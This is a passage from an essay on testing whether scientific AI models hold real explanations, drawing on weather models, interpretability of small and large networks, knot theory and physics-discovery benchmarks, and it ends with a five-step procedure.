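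The third test concerns storms stronger than any in the training data. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a version of FourCastNet, another AI weather model, on past weather with all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed. It forecast ordinary global weather about as accurately as a version trained on the full data, but it could not forecast category 5 storms properly. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, so it had carried over what it learned in other oceans. It could not carry over what it learned from weak storms to strong ones, although the same equations of motion apply to both.

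In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in real events. Several leading AI models were less accurate than ECMWF's physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. They also tended to underestimate how extreme a record would be, and the error grew with the margin by which the event broke the previous record.

Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through 6 September 2026, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. This doesn't contradict the FourCastNet experiment, because the large-scale winds that steer a hurricane are common in past weather, and DeepMind's model learned from thousands of past cyclones, including strong ones. The 2026 storms were therefore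 new cases of a familiar kind. The model's success this season is an excellent reason to use it next year, but a much weaker reason to trust it on a storm in a considerably warmer ocean.

Laboratory versions of these tests allow tighter control. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, tested five kinds of network on eight simulated processes, including waves, turbulent flow and chemical reactions. They varied the speed of change between frames and the complexity of the starting pattern. Errors reached seven or eight times their normal size at speeds outside the training range, but rose much less with unfamiliar starting patterns. Larger networks and more training didn't reliably help. Training first on other physics made the results worse in 37.5 per cent of the comparisons.

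### Getting ideas out of a model

All these tests evaluate the model itself. Researchers can also try to extract an idea from the model and test the idea.

Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum did this completely for a tiny network in 2022. Nielsen tells how they trained it to add two numbers x and y modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. At first the network memorised its examples and did terribly on new ones. After much more training it suddenly got the new ones right. Nanda and Lieberum spent weeks working out what had changed. The network had learned to turn the numbers into waves, and to score each possible answer z by something like

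cos(2πk(x + y − z)/113)

for several values of k. This is as large as it can be when z is the right answer. The memorised examples and the wave method both gave correct answers on the training set, and only the second worked beyond it. Training also penalised large weights, and the wave method needed smaller ones, which is probably why the network switched.

Nobody has done anything as complete for a large scientific model, but people have found recognisable parts. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 (2025) learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA, from bacteria to people, by predicting the next letter. Its developers, working with the company Goodfire, trained a second network to rewrite Evo 2's internal signals as combinations of a few "features" from a large stock, and looked at which stretches of DNA activated each feature. Some features marked the boundaries between the coding and non-coding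 parts of genes. Others marked viral DNA inside bacterial genomes or stretches that code for helices in proteins, although the training data had no labels for any of these.

These features show that Evo 2 learned real biology, but biologists recognised them because they already had the concepts. A feature for something unknown would look like a list of DNA fragments with nothing obvious in common, and researchers would have to guess what the fragments share and test the guess in a laboratory.

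In a search for new antibiotics, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues (2023) tested about 39,000 compounds against a common disease-causing bacterium, trained networks on the results, and used them to score some 12 million others. They then searched each promising molecule for the smallest fragment that was enough for a high score, which gave them chemical patterns that a chemist could read. They bought and tested 283 compounds, and some that shared a pattern killed drug-resistant bacteria and worked in infected mice. A fragment that predicts activity is only part of an explanation, but chemists can change it and test the effect without running the network again.

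Chess players have learned from a program too. Nielsen cites a study of how grandmasters' play changed after DeepMind published games by its program AlphaZero. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, began advancing the pawn at the edge of the board early in the game much more often. He lost no classical games in 2019, and may well have learned some of this from the program. Nielsen points out that copying a habit doesn't reveal why it works. Lisa Schut and colleagues later tried something closer to teaching. They extracted patterns from AlphaZero's internal signals and showed four grandmasters how it played positions that contained them. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind, which is close to passing de Regt's test of understanding.

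**From a network to a theorem.** The best case so far may come from mathematics. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with the mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby on knots, which mathematicians treat as closed loops of string. Each knot has a signature σ, a whole number that people can compute from a drawing of the knot. The space around most knots has a natural geometry, with quantities such as volume. Nobody knew of a strong link between the signature and this geometry.

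The team trained a network to guess the signature from the geometry. It was right 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for always guessing the commonest value. They measured how much the guess moved when they nudged each input, and found that three numbers did most of the work. A network that received only those three did about as well. All three describe the shape of a tube around the knot, and Juhász and Lackenby combined them into one quantity, the slope. They conjectured that twice the signature is close to the slope, with a gap no bigger than the volume allows:

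|2σ − slope| < c₁ vol + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The conjecture held in several large collections of knots, and then the mathematicians constructed knots that broke it. They saw that the trouble came from spaces with a very narrow passage. By adding inj, which measures how narrow the space gets, they were able to prove that for some constant c

|2σ − slope| ≤ c vol/inj³

The network was wrong about one knot in five, an error rate that would be unacceptable for AlphaFold, and the proof does not use the network. It was useful because it helped two experts decide what to investigate.

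Language models can skip the extraction and write down a law themselves. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), an AI agent runs experiments in a simulated world, then submits its law both as code and in words. The benchmark fits the code's constants to data, and another model grades the explanation. In a two-dimensional world, Claude Opus 4.7 used 16 rounds of experiments and correctly reported that gravity weakens as 1/r, not 1/r². That answer is also in textbooks, so worlds with invented laws make a better test. Under the grading rules in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), a law counts only if it gives the right results for every experiment the agent could have run. For altered worlds, the rules also require separate judgments of whether the law is right and whether the agent had evidence for it, because a lucky guess can be correct.

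### A procedure

The experiments suggest five steps for testing whether a prediction tool contains an explanation of some phenomenon.

1. **Check accuracy on unseen cases.** Use cases that nobody could have trained on, such as structures that laboratories have not yet published, and leave out near-copies of the training examples. A tool that fails here has nothing worth explaining, at least for those cases. A pass shows that the tool has captured some regularity. Plenty of mere fits pass, including the Sun-only curve and Ptolemy's epicycles.

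2. **Run a transfer test.** Write down what the proposed explanation and the best simple fit each predict, and choose cases where they disagree, like a star of half the Sun's mass. A failure shows that the tool depends on something particular to its training data. A pass is good evidence that it has learned something more general, but the new cases must lie outside the whole range of the training data. A model trained on stars from half to five Suns could handle a star of three Suns by interpolating, so a star of twenty would be a better test.

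3. **Intervene.** Change one thing that ought to matter and one that ought not to, and compare the tool's responses with experiments. Remove the side chains that hold a molecule, or warm the sea under a hurricane. If the predictions don't move when nature's do, the tool is relying on something that merely goes along with the cause. If they do move, by the right amount, it supports at least some of the what-if answers that an explanation should. A fit could still pass if its training data included many similar interventions. It is also best not to retrain the tool for this test, since retraining can both destroy what it had learned and teach it the answer.

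4. **Look for a principle that somebody can state.** It could be a formula, a mechanism or a short list of what matters and why. Failure here is the hardest to interpret. The principle may be hidden in the weights, or the tool may hold a thousand small rules, or nature may have no short rule to find. Success is also easy to overrate. A search through a hundred million formulas will usually turn up a neat one that fits, and a language model can recite a principle that it met in training. A short formula extracted from a network may also do no more than describe a regularity, as Kepler's laws do.

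5. **Test the principle without the tool.** Give it to people who have never used the model, and have them predict new cases and new interventions, then check the results by experiment or proof. If their predictions fail, the principle was wrong or incomplete, as the first knot conjecture was, even if the tool goes on predicting well. If they succeed, the explanation no longer depends on anyone's trust in the tool. A fit can get through this step only if the new cases are too much like the old ones. Even a pass is not final, as Mercury's orbit showed for Newton's gravity.
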